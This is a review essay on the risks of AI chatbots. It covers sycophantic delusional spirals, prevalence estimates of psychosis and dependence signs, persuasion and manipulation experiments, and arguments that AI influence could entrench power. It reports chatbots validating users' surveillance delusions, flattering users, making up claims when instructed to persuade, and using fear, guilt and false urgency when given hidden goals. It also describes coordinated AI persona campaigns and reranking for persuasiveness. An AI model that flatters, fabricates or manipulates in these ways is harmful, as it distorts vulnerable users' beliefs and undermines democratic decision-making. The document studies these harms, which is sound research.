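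Chandra and colleagues tested whether more careful reasoning would keep users safe by simulating users who update their beliefs perfectly. Each user starts at 50% belief in some yes-or-no fact. In each round, she states an opinion chosen at random in proportion to her current belief. The bot privately looks at two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth, and reports one of them. She then updates her belief.

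An impartial bot picks one of the two at random and reports it truthfully. A sycophantic bot reports whatever will most strengthen the opinion the user has just stated, and makes something up if necessary. The researchers varied π, the share of rounds in which the bot was sycophantic, and ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each value. They counted a conversation as a "catastrophic" spiral if the user became at least 99% sure of the falsehood.

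If the user believes the bot is impartial, each report multiplies her odds on the side it supports by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Twelve more reports for the wrong side than for the right one are enough to make her more than 99% confident in the wrong side. This almost never happened with an impartial bot, but it happened in half the conversations with a bot that was always sycophantic, because the bot reinforced whichever opinion she voiced first. Even when the bot was sycophantic only 10% of the time (π = 0.1), the rate was clearly higher than with an impartial bot. The researchers cite an estimate that leading models are sycophantic 50% to 70% of the time.

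The next version of the bot could choose which evidence to report but couldn't invent any. Spirals were rarer but still became more common as π increased, because even a truthful bot can mislead someone by selecting facts.

The researchers then warned the user how a sycophantic bot behaves, and she tried to judge both how sycophantic hers was and what was true. Spirals became much rarer, but they were still more common than with an impartial bot when π, the bot's level of sycophancy, was between 0.1 and 0.5. Above 0.5 they declined, because constant flattery is easier to detect. Surprisingly, the truthful sycophantic bot misled warned users more often than the lying one did. The researchers suspect that selective truth is harder to detect.

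The unwarned user is not quite the "ideal Bayesian" of the title, because she updates perfectly but from a false belief about her source. The warned user is the harder test, and probability theory limits how often the bot can badly mislead her. If she starts at even odds and her model of the bot is correct, she will become 99% sure of a falsehood in at most about one conversation in 99, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she considers possible. Her remaining risk matters mainly because so many people use chatbots.

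The simulated user also lacks the friends, books or second chatbot that real people usually have, so the model can't predict how many people will develop delusions. But it does show that a spiral doesn't require stupidity or wishful thinking, and that making chatbots more factual wouldn't be enough to prevent one.

When Sharma and colleagues examined real Claude conversations that could distort a user's view of reality, the most common mechanism was sycophantic validation, and fabrication was rare. In one group of conversations, users described coincidences and technical glitches, and Claude treated them as proof of surveillance, using words like "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". Most of the conversations escalated, and users seldom tested the belief against anything outside the chat. Suspecting a chatbot of flattery doesn't reliably help. Chandra and colleagues note that Torres and Brooks both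 came to suspect this of their chatbots, and both carried on.

### How often the warning signs appear

Two companies have published estimates from their own traffic. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) counts users who were active in a given week. Sharma and colleagues counted conversations, using 1.5 million that took place on Anthropic's Claude.ai during one week of December 2025.

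| What the company looked for | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% of weekly users | OpenAI |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% of weekly users | OpenAI |
| Signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% of weekly users | OpenAI |
| Severe potential to distort the user's view of reality | 0.076% of conversations | Sharma and colleagues |
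| Signs that the user adopted a distorted view | 0.048% of conversations | Sharma and colleagues |
| Signs that the user took an action at odds with their own values | 0.018% of conversations | Sharma and colleagues |

Sharma and colleagues cite a figure of over 800 million weekly ChatGPT users in 2025. With that many users, OpenAI's percentages would mean that about 560,000 people a week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 1.2 million show signs of suicidal planning. The groups overlap, so adding them would count some people twice.

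Neither number measures how many people ChatGPT has harmed. People have psychotic episodes and suicidal thoughts without chatbots, and with that many users, some will mention them to ChatGPT. The 0.15% would also include someone whom ChatGPT then persuaded to call a friend.

The numbers are also unreliable as counts of ill people, because the signs are rare. For example, if 100 users in a million are in a psychotic episode, a detector that catches all of them but wrongly flags one healthy user in a thousand will also flag about 1,000 healthy people. OpenAI acknowledges this problem and warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve. The estimates must also miss some ill people, since some never tell the chatbot how they feel.

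The Claude figures come closer to measuring harm, because Sharma and colleagues looked for signs that users had adopted a false belief or acted on one. Some users had ended relationships or confronted people they believed to be conspirators. But another model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the conversations. Its ratings fell within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, which is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. The researchers also saw only one conversation at a time, so they couldn't tell whether a user already held the belief before the chat or what happened afterward.

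Users' ratings don't help to find the worst cases. In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were lower than average when people had sent messages that Claude drafted and then regretted it ("it wasn't me", some wrote). People tend to notice when a message has caused trouble, but someone with a new delusion thinks the conversation went well, so a company that tracked only satisfaction would count it as a success.

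In the same sample, the share of conversations with potential for disempowerment rose between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025. Claude or its users may have changed, or different people may have started leaving ratings. Sharma and colleagues don't claim to know which.

### Heavy use and dependence

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial of ChatGPT by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers randomly assigned 981 adults to use text, a neutral voice or an emotionally expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they chose. They asked everyone to chat for at least five minutes a day. Questionnaires measured loneliness, time with other people, compulsive use and emotional dependence, which meant feeling a need for the chatbot and being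 upset without it.

Participants who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended the month lonelier and more dependent, and they saw less of other people. The researchers controlled for each person's scores at the start, but participants chose how long to chat beyond the minimum. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might well chat more and feel lonelier, without either causing the other.

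The randomised comparisons are better evidence of cause, and they show small effects. On a scale from 1 to 5, people with either voice scored roughly 0.1 lower on dependence than people with text, and the advantage faded with heavier use. People assigned personal conversations ended up slightly lonelier but slightly less dependent than people who chose their own topics. These comparisons aren't purely random, because the researchers adjusted for time spent chatting, and voice itself made people chat longer.

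Every participant used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether using one is better or worse than not using one. Loneliness and socialising both fell a little over the month, but the researchers say that holidays or the season could explain these changes.

The participants were also light users, averaging 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes. Brooks averaged more than 14 hours a day during his three weeks with ChatGPT. A companion study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), examined over 3 million real conversations and found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional ones. If dependence is a problem of the heaviest users, a trial of such light users was likely to miss most of it.

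### What one flattering conversation does

The best experimental evidence of harm concerns people's judgement. Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being in the wrong in a dispute taken from Reddit and read a reply that either took their side or didn't. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives for eight turns with a chatbot that the researchers had set either to endorse what they had done or to disapprove of it.

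After the live conversation, people who had used the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about 25% more in the right than the other participants did, and were about 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received sycophantic ones. Participants also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again.

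Neither a friendlier tone nor telling people that the reply came from a person made a significant difference to how they judged themselves. Flattery influenced people of many different backgrounds and personalities. This suggests that the risk is not limited to very vulnerable people, even though the best-known cases of harm involve extreme beliefs.

The experiments had no neutral chatbot for comparison because people took supposedly neutral replies as mild approval, so the researchers compared approval with disapproval. Some of the difference may therefore come from the critical chatbot persuading people to apologise. The experiments also measured intentions straight afterwards, and nobody knows whether participants still felt the same a week later. A brief rise in self-righteousness could become lasting damage to someone's judgement if they took every quarrel to the same chatbot for years,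 but no experiment has tested this.

### Whether the chatbot caused the harm

The worst outcomes, delusions and suicides, are known mainly from individual cases. Chandra and colleagues report that the Human Line Project had documented almost 300 cases of delusional spirals, and that serious cases had been linked to at least 14 deaths and five wrongful-death lawsuits against AI companies. Those figures come from news reports of late 2025, and more suits have followed. A collection of cases can show that a harm happens and what it looks like, but not how common it is, because nobody knows how many similar cases went unreported or how many people had the same kind of conversation and were fine.

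The claims in the lawsuits brought by Brooks, Adam Raine's parents and others are allegations. The suit over the Florida State University shooting concerns harm to people who weren't using the chatbot, so it requires different proof.

Legal complaints are meant to present one side. Lawyers choose the most damaging passages from the chats, and families sue after the worst outcomes. Still, a lawsuit can force a company to hand over complete chat logs and internal records, which outside researchers rarely get.

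Any one case has at least three possible explanations. The chatbot may have started the belief or the suicidal thinking, it may have made an existing problem much worse, or the person may have been falling ill anyway and would have expressed the same delusion elsewhere. People entering a manic episode often sleep little and talk a great deal, so many hours of conversation with a chatbot could be a symptom as easily as a cause.

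Brooks and Torres had no previous mental illness, which counts somewhat against the third history, though everyone who develops a mental illness has a first episode. ChatGPT also told Brooks that he had made a discovery before he was convinced of it, so it was doing more than listening. For people who were already ill, the most likely explanation seems to be that chatbots made their illness worse. Sharma and colleagues found that signs of false belief or regretted action were more common among users who were more vulnerable or attached. That pattern could arise because chatbots do the most damage to people already in trouble, or because troubled people hold more false beliefs to begin with.

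None of these studies estimates what epidemiologists call the *attributable fraction*, the share of observed cases that would not have happened without the AI system. OpenAI's 0.07% could include thousands of people a week whom ChatGPT has made ill, or very few.

Chatbots also help some people. Fang and colleagues cite earlier studies in which even short-term chatbot use reduced loneliness, and research suggesting that a chatbot can help prevent suicide. The benefit depends heavily on what other support a person has, since a chatbot may be a poor substitute for a friend but still much better than nobody. Among the Claude conversations that showed heavy reliance, most users had at least some human support, but in about a quarter that support had collapsed.

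Success with a chatbot built for therapy wouldn't show that a general chatbot like ChatGPT is safe for users' mental health. Designers of a therapy chatbot can restrict what it talks about, its users know they are being treated, and clinicians can step in if someone gets worse. A general chatbot has none of these safeguards by default, and the same person may use it to work on a spreadsheet in the morning and to discuss a secret mission they believe they are on at night.

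Chatbots could benefit many people and seriously harm a few, but trials of ordinary size can detect only the benefit, such as a small average gain in mood. At OpenAI's rate of 0.07%, fewer than one of the 981 people in the MIT and OpenAI trial would be expected to show signs of psychosis or mania. An AI company could test for such harm much better than any university could, by giving a random share of its users a less agreeable version and comparing how many people in each group later show signs of a delusion.

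## How far AI systems can change what people believe and do

The evidence on persuasion is much stronger than the evidence on delusions because it includes large randomised experiments. These leave little doubt that a chatbot can shift opinions in a few minutes of conversation. It is much harder to say whether a chatbot can swing an election, partly because researchers pay the participants in these experiments to listen.

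### How a persuasion experiment works

A typical experiment begins by asking participants how far they agree with a political statement, on a scale from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigns each person to one of two groups. The treatment group chats with an AI model that has instructions to argue for the statement, and the control group chats with one about something unrelated. Everyone then rates the statement again, and the effect is the gap between the groups' final averages:

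$$\text{effect} = \text{average in the treatment group} - \text{average in the control group}$$

Suppose both groups start at 40, the treatment group ends at 53 and the control group ends at 42. The effect is 11 percentage points, not 13, because the control group also moved two points without persuasion. Random assignment makes it unlikely that some other difference between the groups explains the gap.

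An 11-point effect is the average change across a group of people. Everyone might have moved by 11 points, or a fifth of them by 55 points while the rest didn't change, so the figure doesn't mean that 11% of people changed sides. To see whether the change lasts, researchers ask the same people again weeks or months later and calculate what share of the original effect is left.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

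The broadest experiments on political persuasion by AI are reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025). Almost 77,000 adults in the UK talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. Talking with GPT-4o shifted people's opinions 41% more than reading a 200-word message by the same model.

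Larger models and arguments tailored to each person both increased persuasion, but by less than many people had feared. A tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model came with about 1.6 extra points of persuasion. Giving the model personal information about the participant added 0.4 points on average, and no method of personalising added more than one point.

*Post-training*, the adjustment of a model after it has learned to predict text, made more difference. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, though the two were probably the same size. The researchers also trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which reply would be most persuasive. The chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies at every turn and sent the one with the highest score. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model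 from about 6 points to 9, level with the older GPT-4o. Safeguards at the big AI companies therefore wouldn't stop a determined group with modest resources.

The models' instructions also affected how persuasive they were. Models told to use facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Some subtler techniques from political psychology, such as appealing to the listener's own moral values, were less effective than that basic instruction to persuade. Across the eight strategies, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 more points of persuasion.

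This made the chatbots' claims less accurate. An AI fact-checker, whose ratings agreed well with those of professionals, judged 81% of all claims accurate. But for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share fell from 78% to 62% when the instructions called for facts and evidence. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues estimated that a chatbot with the most persuasive combination of settings would shift opinions by 15.9 points. In those conditions, the models made about 22 claims per conversation, and 30% of them were inaccurate.

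The falsehoods themselves didn't seem to add to persuasion, since one model that the researchers told to make facts up made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Perhaps the falsehoods appear because a model that has to make many claims runs out of true ones. Even accurate claims can mislead by omission, as David Rand, a senior author of the study, notes in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026).

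### Presidential candidates and campaign adverts

Many people have only a loose opinion on any given policy, so a better test is whether a chatbot can change how they feel about a presidential candidate. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments around the 2024 US presidential election, a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelics, and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. In the US experiment, 2,306 citizens talked with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. According to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*, the researchers told the chatbot to be respectful and factual and to acknowledge the person's views.

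Talking to a pro-Harris chatbot for about six minutes moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, put this at roughly four times the average effect of the adverts that researchers tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections. Chatbots had a much weaker effect on people who already favoured the candidate the chatbot was promoting. The 3.9-point shift is well below the roughly 10 points that chatbots often achieve on policies, which suggests that people's support for candidates is harder to change than their views on policies.

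Chatbots told to be truthful were still not even-handed. Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai warn in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary quoted by Nature Asia (2025), that gaps in a model's knowledge can spread "uneven inaccuracies" despite such instructions.

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments, with more than 10,000 people, that compared chatbots with video adverts. Anthropic's Claude did about as well as a three-minute video of a teacher, and no better than real campaign adverts of 30 to 60 seconds. The chatbots were told to listen, build rapport and show compassion, as good canvassers do, which may have made them less persuasive if facts work better. The experiments also used early models. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026)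 reports tests of seven newer models, which outperformed standard campaign adverts.

### Debaters, canvassers and the speed of typing

A skilled person should be harder for AI to beat than an advert, because a person can reply. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how well leading AI models and several groups of people could persuade others in typed conversations about ten UK policies. The strongest group of people was 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions. They chose the policies themselves, spent about eight paid hours on research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The people they tried to persuade didn't know whether they were talking to a human or an AI.

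| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | The AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online survey workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching lasted about eight hours. Debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. They used more facts afterwards, but the improvement was too small to rule out chance. No individual debater, canvasser or survey worker clearly outperformed the AI.

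The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It sent 294 words per reply almost instantly, whereas the debaters needed a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The chat software blocked pasting, so a debater with prepared answers might do better in real life.

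An AI that makes 37 claims in 15 minutes is very close to the imaginary chatbot that won a debate with forty claims. Its listeners didn't seem to notice which claims were false. The share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether people felt their partner had lied, and people felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones.

### Getting people to act

People can agree with a cause and do nothing about it. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) studied action directly by having chatbots ask 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A signature counted only if the person went to a separate website and gave a name and email address. Conversations with the chatbots raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage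 points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

Across the chatbot versions in the first experiment, there was almost no correlation (0.05) between the effect on people's opinions and the effect on whether they signed. Facts about the issue worked very well for changing opinions but were the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures. A mixture of all the strategies, including emotional appeals and help with planning when to act, was best for getting signatures. The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause, while opinions changed mostly among those who didn't. An AI system could therefore mobilise a movement's sympathisers without changing anyone's mind, and an experiment that measured only opinions would miss this effect.

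In one part of the contest between AI and human experts, participants had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after a conversation. Some talked to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Others talked to Claude Opus 4.6, which had instructions to explain what a donation would achieve. Compared with a chat about something unrelated, the canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence.

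That is a threefold difference, but the sum was very small and the donors had only just earned it. The canvassers also had to type, so they lost any advantage they normally get from being seen and heard. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues offered the same people another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

### Trying to manipulate and succeeding

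Most of these experiments count a changed mind the same way whether or not the AI was honest. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), the Google DeepMind study that King announced, compares Gemini 3 Pro's propensity to use manipulative tactics with its *efficacy*, meaning how often people changed their beliefs or behaviour.

The study had 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India, who made choices about public policy, investments or food supplements. About a third read a set of one-sided information cards. The others talked to Gemini, which the researchers had given a hidden goal, such as steering participants towards the riskier of two funds. The researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics in half of these conversations. In the other half, they gave it the goal without those tactics and told it not to deceive anyone.

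In the policy conversations, the model used at least one of eight manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency, in 30.3% of its replies when it was instructed to manipulate. Without those instructions, it did so in 8.8%. Both versions persuaded people better than the cards did, but they did not differ significantly from each other. In the conversations about investments and supplements, the more manipulative version did better on one measure for each topic and no better on the rest.

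Appeals to fear and guilt tended to be associated with less change in belief, and attacks on other groups with more. These are only correlations. A model might appeal to guilt when someone is already resisting, which would make guilt look ineffective even if it helped a little.

So a company would have to measure both manipulative tactics and influence to learn how much influence its model has and how the model gained it. The 8.8% figure is also weak evidence about everyday chats, in which the model usually has no hidden goal. The efficacy measure includes people whom the model persuaded honestly, so it can't serve as a count of successful manipulation.

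The results varied so much by subject and country that a single score for "manipulativeness" would mean little. Chatbots were most effective on investments and least effective on health. Indian participants differed significantly from British and American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons, which is a reason for caution about the many persuasion studies done only in Britain or America. Akbulut and colleagues used invented funds and supplements because they couldn't put people at real risk. They didn't study companionship or romance, so this research doesn't cover long, close relationships with a chatbot, which feature in some of the worst individual cases.

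### Why the effects shrink outside the laboratory

A message has to reach people before it can persuade them, and the experiments skip that step by paying people for their attention. Chen and colleagues instead tried to recruit people through adverts on Meta's platforms. One advert offered a dollar for chatting with the bot. Of the 8,253 people who saw it, 73 (fewer than 1%) sent the bot at least two messages.

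Chen and colleagues then estimated the cost of winning one voter. Each conversation with an unpaid volunteer from Meta cost $3.68. If a conversation still moves 5% of people some weeks later, that is $3.68 ÷ 0.05, or about $74 per voter. The cheapest method, a commercial survey panel, came to $48 per voter. They estimated $100 per voter for video adverts, so chatbots looked cheaper.

That comparison depends heavily on how much of an advert's survey effect is assumed to survive on YouTube, where people skip, mute and ignore adverts. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign professionals to estimate this share. The median answer was 14%, and the lowest was 1%. They used the lowest figure for the adverts but did not reduce the chatbots' effect at all. With the median answer, the cost of the adverts would fall to about $7 per voter, far less than the cost of any of the chatbots. Chen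 and colleagues acknowledge that they treated the two methods differently, and they conclude overall that chatbots were not yet a substantially greater threat than ordinary campaigning.

Past research gives good reason for pessimism about persuasion in real campaigns. In 2018, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman examined 49 field experiments and concluded that campaign contact has minimal persuasive effects in general elections. Voters in those elections hear from both sides. If two candidates use equally good chatbots on the same people, most of the effect should cancel out, whereas participants in chatbot experiments generally hear from only one side.

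Persuasion also fades, as the follow-up surveys show.

| Experiments | Time since the conversation | Share of the AI's effect remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues | One month | 36% to 42% |
| Lin and colleagues | More than a month | About a third |
| Chen and colleagues | Five weeks | 38% or 57%, depending on the measure |
| Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues | Five to ten months | 14% |

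In the longest follow-up, an effect of 12.9 points had fallen to 1.9. That is still remarkable for one short conversation with a stranger, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. But a campaign relying on this effect would have to talk to people shortly before the vote, or more than once.

### What a 10-point effect could do to an election

Suppose a chatbot has a 10-point effect on the people who talk to it, 5% of voters do so, and 40% of the effect remains on election day. The average shift across all voters is

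$$10 \times 0.05 \times 0.40 = 0.2 \text{ points}$$

If the 10 points mean that one in ten of the people reached would switch candidates, then 0.2% of all voters would switch. Among 10 million voters, that is 20,000 people. Each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so the gap between the candidates changes by 40,000 votes, which is enough to decide a very close election but not most others. If the 10 points are on an opinion scale, fewer votes would probably change, because many people will warm to a candidate without switching.

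Changing one number at a time shows which of them matters most.

| What changes | Calculation | Average shift, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 × 5% × 40% | 0.2 |
| The effect is 3.9 points, as it was on likely Trump voters | 3.9 × 5% × 40% | 0.08 |
| The effect is 15.9 points, the estimate for the most persuasive settings | 15.9 × 5% × 40% | 0.32 |
| 0.9% of voters take part, as in the Meta test | 10 × 0.9% × 40% | 0.04 |
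| Half of all voters take part | 10 × 50% × 40% | 2 |
| 14% of the effect remains, as after several months | 10 × 5% × 14% | 0.07 |
| People vote straight after the conversation | 10 × 5% × 100% | 0.5 |

An opponent with its own chatbot would reduce any of these figures. If that chatbot were equally persuasive and reached another 4% of voters, the net shift in the starting case would fall from 0.2 points to 0.04.

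Over these plausible ranges, the size of the effect changes the result about fourfold, persistence about sevenfold, and the share of voters reached more than fiftyfold. The size of the effect therefore matters least here, although it is the subject of the most alarming headline, that AI can out-argue a world champion debater. Getting half of all voters to talk to the same chatbot would matter far more, even if the chatbot argued no better than a mediocre volunteer.

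### How AI might reach more people

The canvassers in the donation experiment earned £140 an hour, while running the AI model for one of Chen and colleagues' conversations cost about five cents. Burtell and Woodside pointed out in *Artificial Influence* (2023) that an AI system never tires of a conversation and can come back as often as is useful. Regular contact might make up for the fading of persuasive effects, though researchers don't yet know whether the effects of repeated conversations add up or whether people get bored.

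Low cost doesn't help if nobody replies, but campaigns can find people to talk to without Meta adverts. US campaigns send billions of text messages each election cycle, and some already have volunteers hold two-way conversations by text. If AI replaced those volunteers, voters wouldn't have to form a new habit.

An everyday assistant doesn't have to recruit people, because its users start the conversations themselves, sometimes about politics. A company that wanted to favour one side could reach all of its users at once, with no opponent present. If half of all voters used an assistant that had an effect of only two points on them, and daily use kept the effect from fading, the average shift across all voters would be one point, five times the starting case above.

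Most people failed to detect the biased writing assistant that Bengio and colleagues describe. Users might still notice an assistant's bias and leave, and a company that got caught would suffer serious damage. Users' trust in an assistant might make it more persuasive than the unfamiliar chatbots in the experiments, as Chen and colleagues expect, but there is little direct evidence of this so far.

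Coordinated personas are another way to reach people who would never choose to debate a chatbot. One operator runs many AI accounts, each with its own name, history and style, and has them agree with one another in places where people already talk. Readers may count them as independent opinions. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 20% chance that a local candidate is corrupt, and she treats each neighbour who says so as weak evidence, multiplying her odds by 1.2. Ten apparent neighbours multiply her odds by 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2, which raises her estimate to 61%. If one operator runs all ten accounts, she has heard at most one opinion, and her estimate should have risen to 23% at most.

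Users of a flattering chatbot overcount repeated claims in the same way, but here the repetition seems to come from different people. Real readers may be more suspicious, and platforms can make fake accounts harder to create by verifying users' identities. The experiments on debaters, voters and petitions don't show how well the tactic works, because they all paired each participant with a single persuader.

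Telling people that they are talking to an AI probably won't make it much less persuasive. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, Claude was as persuasive when it introduced itself as an AI as when it claimed to be human. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues cite another study in which labeling AI-written messages didn't reduce their effect.

### AI in real campaigns in 2025 and 2026

According to Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, there are reports that political campaigns and influence operations (coordinated, usually covert attempts to shift a population's opinions or behaviour) have started using AI to exchange written messages with voters and other people. They cite a July 2026 NPR report on political text messages, a Convos case study of a Wisconsin Supreme Court election, and Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse of its models.

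Sources like these can show that someone is using a technique, but not that it changed any votes. To show that, a campaign would have to leave a random group of voters alone and compare them with the voters it contacted. Campaigns could do this fairly easily, since they often have lists of phone numbers. The people behind a covert operation have no reason to publish such a test, so outsiders usually have to judge its effect from what they can see.

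AI companies can see mostly public posts. They found that AI-written posts were not widely shared, which is good evidence that those posts had no large effects up to that time. It is much weaker evidence about private conversations, because when a voter changes her mind while texting with a chatbot, there is no post for others to share.

Some of AI's influence on politics happens without an influence operation. AI writes a growing share of social media posts, including in political forums, and X users now publicly ask Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to settle political arguments. Researchers studied this practice during Portugal's 2025 elections. Everyone reading the thread sees Grok's answer, including people who did not choose to ask a chatbot about politics.

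## Influence as a cause of larger catastrophes

A chatbot that tipped a close election would do serious damage, but it wouldn't kill anyone directly. Many researchers who study the risks of AI influence worry less about that damage than about what it could lead to, such as a bungled response to an epidemic or a dictatorship that nobody can remove. Nobody has shown that AI influence has caused a disaster on that scale, so the case for worrying consists mostly of arguments. Numbered premises make these arguments easier to check, because the conclusion no longer follows if any premise is false.

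### A society that can't agree on the facts

Seger, Avin and colleagues (2020), in *Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies*, define *epistemic security* as a society's ability to reliably avert threats to the processes that produce and distribute reliable information. They developed their ideas in workshops about invented but plausible crises. These included a global health crisis, an economic collapse and "epistemic babble", in which the public can no longer tell truth from fiction, according to CSER's *Tackling misinformation during crisis*, a summary by a Cambridge research centre. Their concern leads to an argument like this:

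1. To get through a serious crisis, a democratic society has to coordinate what millions of people do.
2. People can coordinate only if they can find reliable information and are willing to act on it.
3. AI makes reliable information harder to recognise, or makes people less willing to believe it.
4. The damage is large enough to make a society fail in a crisis that it would otherwise have handled.

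Responding to a crisis requires coordination and reliable information. Seger and colleagues described problems with technology's effect on information that existed before ChatGPT: competition for attention comes at the expense of truth, closed communities reject information that challenges their views, and it is getting harder to judge whether a source is trustworthy. AI could worsen all of these, but it could also help, as it did when GPT-4 talked people out of conspiracy theories. International Security Journal's *Exploring epistemic security* points out that good information has never been easier to spread, though people also have to respond to it.

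The weakest premise is that the damage would be large enough to change the outcome. Suppose each person who catches a new virus infects three others, and isolating prevents 80% of those infections. If a share $c$ of infected people isolate, the average number of new infections per case is

$$R = 3 \times (1 - 0.8c)$$

If the share of people who isolate falls from 90% to 80%, $R$ rises from 0.84 to 1.08, and the epidemic grows instead of shrinking. After ten rounds of infection, 1,000 new cases per round would become about 175 at 90% isolation and 2,160 at 80%. But if only 60% isolated at first, $R$ would already be 1.56, and losing another ten points would only make a failed response somewhat worse. A moderate loss of trust can therefore decide whether an epidemic grows, but only in a society where $R$ is already close to 1. Moving a whole population by ten points would also take far more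 reach than chatbot campaigns have shown so far.

Seger (2023) avoids this problem in *Should Epistemic Security Be a Priority GCR Cause Area?* (GCR stands for global catastrophic risk). She argues that the level of epistemic security a society needs is rising, without claiming that epistemic security is in a dire state or will get much worse. For example, a society that has months to correct rumours in a slow epidemic may have only days in a fast one, so it could fail without having become any worse at handling information.

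This is a good reason to work on epistemic security, but a weaker reason to blame AI influence, since the more dangerous crises would be the main problem. It also means influence and mass-casualty risks aren't independent. An engineered virus would probably kill more people in a country where few believed the health authorities.

*Epistemic Security for Crisis Resilience* (Seger, 2026), a report for the think tank Demos, says that hyperrealistic fake content and growing distrust of governments and news media are making epistemic security harder to defend. But the report's crises also came from expert workshops, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why crisis resilience depends on epistemic security*. Workshops can show how a response might fail, but not how likely that is.

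### Persuasion as a route to power

A government or movement could also use AI influence deliberately. In *Persuasion Tools*, Kokotajlo (2020) quotes a prediction that people will be able to give a system any conclusion and a target audience, and get back the most convincing arguments. Kokotajlo himself expected that such tools would improve slowly, that defences would improve too, and that society would get worse at working out what is true, but not massively worse.

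Barnes (2021), in *Risks from AI persuasion*, describes how an assistant could gain great influence without brilliant rhetoric. It gives correct answers on everyday matters that users can check, so they come to trust it on matters that they can't. Eventually they let it summarise the news for them, and they find it hard to switch to another product. The argument from there to lasting power has four steps:

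1. Millions of people come to rely on AI assistants, tutors or companions for news, advice and company.
2. A government, company or movement controls what those systems say.
3. Months or years of contact change people's views about who should hold power.
4. People who have changed their views shut out rival sources, so the change becomes permanent.

People already ask chatbots for advice, and developers decide a lot about how those chatbots behave. The persuasion experiments tested short conversations, so the effect of years of contact is unknown. Barnes compares the possible influence of a companion bot to that of a charismatic, opinionated partner.

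Permanence is the hardest step to defend. The Soviet state controlled schools, newspapers and broadcasting for about seventy years and still collapsed. Barnes answers that people pass on ideologies imperfectly, and that persuasive AI could make this process much less imperfect. Parents who feared manipulation by a rival group's AI would also have a reason to keep their children away from other views. Barnes thinks the result, in an extreme case, could be stable authoritarianism or isolated ideological groups that can barely cooperate.

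Even very effective indoctrination would leave a dictator dependent on other people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) points out that totalitarian states still need human police and soldiers, who can refuse orders. AI could replace many of them. A regime that used AI both to persuade its citizens and to police those who weren't persuaded would be much harder to remove than one that could only persuade.

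Beliefs could also become locked in without anyone planning it. Barnes warned that AI systems trained on simple customer feedback could entrench people's existing misconceptions, which would be society-wide sycophancy. Even a sincere effort to make AI truthful could lock in the mistakes of whoever decides what counts as true.

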